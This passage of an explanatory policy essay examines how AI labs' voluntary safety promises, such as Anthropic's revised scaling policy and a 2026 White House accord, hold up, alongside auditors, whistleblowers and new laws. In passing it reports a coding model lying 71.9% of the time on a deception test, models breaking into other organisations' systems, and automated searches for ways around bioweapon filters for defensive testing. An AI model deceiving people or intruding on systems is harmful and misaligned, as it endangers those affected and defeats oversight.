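Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that protecting model weights from theft by foreign states moved to the recommendations, while existing safeguards stayed.

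Anthropic also promised more reporting, regardless of what its rivals do. It committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risks. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments".

An appendix contains three promises that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic originally defined as ones that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

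| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall safety, and to delay until it can |
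| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Neither of Anthropic's two promises to delay applies if it has close rivals and one of them is careless, which is the situation the company gives as its reason for rewriting the policy. A revision in April added that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. Anthropic itself also judges the evidence, and it can have strong evidence about its rivals' safeguards only if the rivals disclose them.

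Anthropic mainly argues that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gave another reason, which Gallagher quotes. He said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could have forced a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under that pressure.

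Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Williams and Freund found this escape clause in a footnote. The 2023 version of the policy limited it to an extreme emergency, and the second version extended it to cases where any rival was about to reach a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

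Critics reply that Anthropic let people believe in a firmer promise. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment in almost every conversation on the subject. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, as saying he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in it.

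Williams and Freund ended up more sympathetic, because they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. But they think a real pause would have alerted the public in a way a Risk Report can't. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

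The argument about rivals is reasonable, since few companies will stick to a burdensome promise that their competitors ignore. But it was just as reasonable in 2023, when Anthropic began to earn a reputation from a pledge that it now says it can't keep alone.

Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times since February, and it publishes the old versions with the changes marked (Anthropic, 2026). Under the July version, which was still current in early December, the company must disclose whenever it redacts something in a Risk Report. However, it now guarantees the unredacted report to only 200 employees, instead of everyone with regular clearance.

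It has also twice changed its definition of automated AI research, which determines when a heavily redacted report must go to an outside reviewer. Under the latest wording, a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it just as much. In November the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

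### Precise wording

A promise is easier to evade if its wording leaves room for argument. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards in OpenAI's safety framework against the model pursuing its own goals. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. Two outside critics saw no ambiguity, but no independent body could settle the matter before the launch.

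Numerical limits strengthen a promise, but not enough on their own. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and argued that the limit did not apply to such models. Because the limit was a number, outsiders could immediately see that the model exceeded it, but xAI still decided which models the limit covered. A firm promise would also define its scope and name someone other than the company to rule on exceptions.

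### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four commitments cover internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by independent directors (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the companies had already adopted several of these practices.

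The accord set no deadlines, so no company could be late in meeting its commitments. The signatories and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines on 3 December.

| Commitment in September | Deadline set in December | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour | A roadmap by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict each company's own standards must be |
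| An internal team that checks the controls | By 31 December 2026 | Its size and powers |
| An independent outside auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 | When the audit must finish |
| An independent board committee | A first compliance review by 31 January 2027, as an aim | What happens if it doesn't meet |

The accord is still "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Their reports go to the board committee, and none of the four commitments mentions publishing them. A company could therefore meet every deadline without telling the public anything about its models. The deadlines still help, because from 1 January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is.

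The signatories also have political reasons to comply. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). In October the task force told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

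Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. It has a wider reach than the American document but weaker terms. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents, while Google and Meta signed only the American one. Neither the United States nor China joined the Paris Call.

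The shared alerts are more reciprocal than anything in the White House accord, since each signatory would learn from the others' failures. But a company can report only the incidents it notices, and its partners may be unable to detect the ones it withholds.

### Auditors, contracts and people inside the company

An independent auditor shortens the time in which a lab can break a promise unnoticed. Anthropic's policy has unusually detailed rules on independence for reviews of its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on companies like it for income. Anthropic asks the reviewer to publish its comments within 30 days, and these may criticise how the company handled the review. But the policy requires a review only for a heavily redacted report on a highly capable model, or when the company's trust asks for one. Amodei writes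 that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's.

Without outside review, a company decides for itself whether it has kept a promise. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met one goal almost three months early. It had built an automated system to find ways around the filters that block questions about biological weapons, and judged the system at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The goal had a date and a test of completion, as a milestone should, but Anthropic set the test and scored the result.

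Even an honest audit achieves little if the standard is weak. Just before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a compliance document for the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it. Accounting handles this better. An expert nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit, so companies don't choose the rules for their own audits.

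Contracts work when the other party can withhold something, such as the next instalment of a grant. Two labs could use the same idea if each deposited money with a third party and lost it for failing to publish an agreed report on time. The deposit would have to exceed what a lab could gain by not publishing. Such contracts seem to be rare, probably because labs prefer promises they can revise.

Corporate structure can give somebody inside the company a reason to object. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and since April 2026 it has had the power to approve outside reviewers. But the board can change the safety policy without the trust's approval, as long as it consults the trust first. Anthropic and OpenAI's main company are both public benefit corporations, so their directors may weigh the public's interests against profit. The public can't enforce this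 duty, because Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over it, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

Employees often know about a broken promise long before an auditor does. According to a New York Times report cited by Basu, OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety concerns months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches of its policy, to give them more than one person to report to, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. SB 53 gives legal protection mainly to employees whose job is to assess or manage serious risks. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

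### What the law requires

Some former voluntary promises are now legal duties. The American laws in the table apply in full only to the largest developers.

| Law | In force | What developers must publish | What else they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Since August 2025 for new models, with fines since 2 August 2026 | A summary of training data | Give authorities documentation on request. For models with systemic risk, test them, secure them and report serious incidents without undue delay |
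| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each new frontier model | Follow the framework, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | A safety framework | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | A safety framework | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |

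The details on New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's AB 2013 separately requires a summary of training data but has no penalties of its own.

SB 53 strengthens published promises by making it illegal for a large developer to violate its own framework. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a silent revision could be illegal. But the law also gives companies a reason to put as little as possible in the framework.

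The EU can impose much larger fines than California or New York. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year, or $1 million in under half an hour. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be nearly $600 million for a company that size. In terms of the two-lab game, the American fines are probably much smaller than what a lab can gain by withholding. Bad publicity and the risk of repeated fines may deter companies more than the amount of a single fine.

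None of these laws requires a lab to release its weights, training code or datasets to the public, publish a compute figure, or do joint research with a rival or a university. The AI Act comes closest, letting the European Commission demand access to a model, including its source code, but only to evaluate it. Promises of release and joint research therefore still depend on contracts, reputation and the lab's own interests.

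### Are transparency rules enough?

*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early defence of voluntary policies, said that such policies could reduce risk considerably but were no substitute for regulation. Anthropic's Amodei says the company supported transparency laws first because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, and badly aimed rules might have created paperwork and missed the real risks. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to justify regulating AI models like aircraft.

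Anthropic's proposal from that month would require developers to hire independent evaluators, let the government block dangerous models, and tie fines to global revenue, with higher fines for repeated violations. Amodei's November essay adds embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. The argument for going further than disclosure is that a company could comply with a law that requires only a report by truthfully reporting that its model is dangerous and releasing it anyway.

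David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He was accusing the industry of shaping the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is fair, because large labs can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than their challengers can, and Anthropic sells access to closed models while some of its competitors give theirs away. A power to block releases would affect open-weight models most, since a regulator can't recall them after release and will want more certainty beforehand.

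Other parts of the proposal weaken the charge of capture. It exempts companies below high thresholds for revenue or research spending, and its revenue-based fines would cost Anthropic a great deal. The present system is also open to capture, since it lets companies write the frameworks they are legally judged against. Gallagher expects such a system to converge on the weakest rules. The policy writer Dean Ball, however, sees SB 53's flexibility as arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define good standards.

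Gallagher proposes that legislators set the goals and licensed private bodies work out the technical tests under government supervision, an idea she takes from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. That would deal with Ball's objection, but the testing bodies could come to depend on the few large labs that pay them. Congress could also make matters worse by overriding the state laws without replacing them. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding them and proposed no federal duty to publish a safety framework. Anthropic opposes an override unless the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own proposal.
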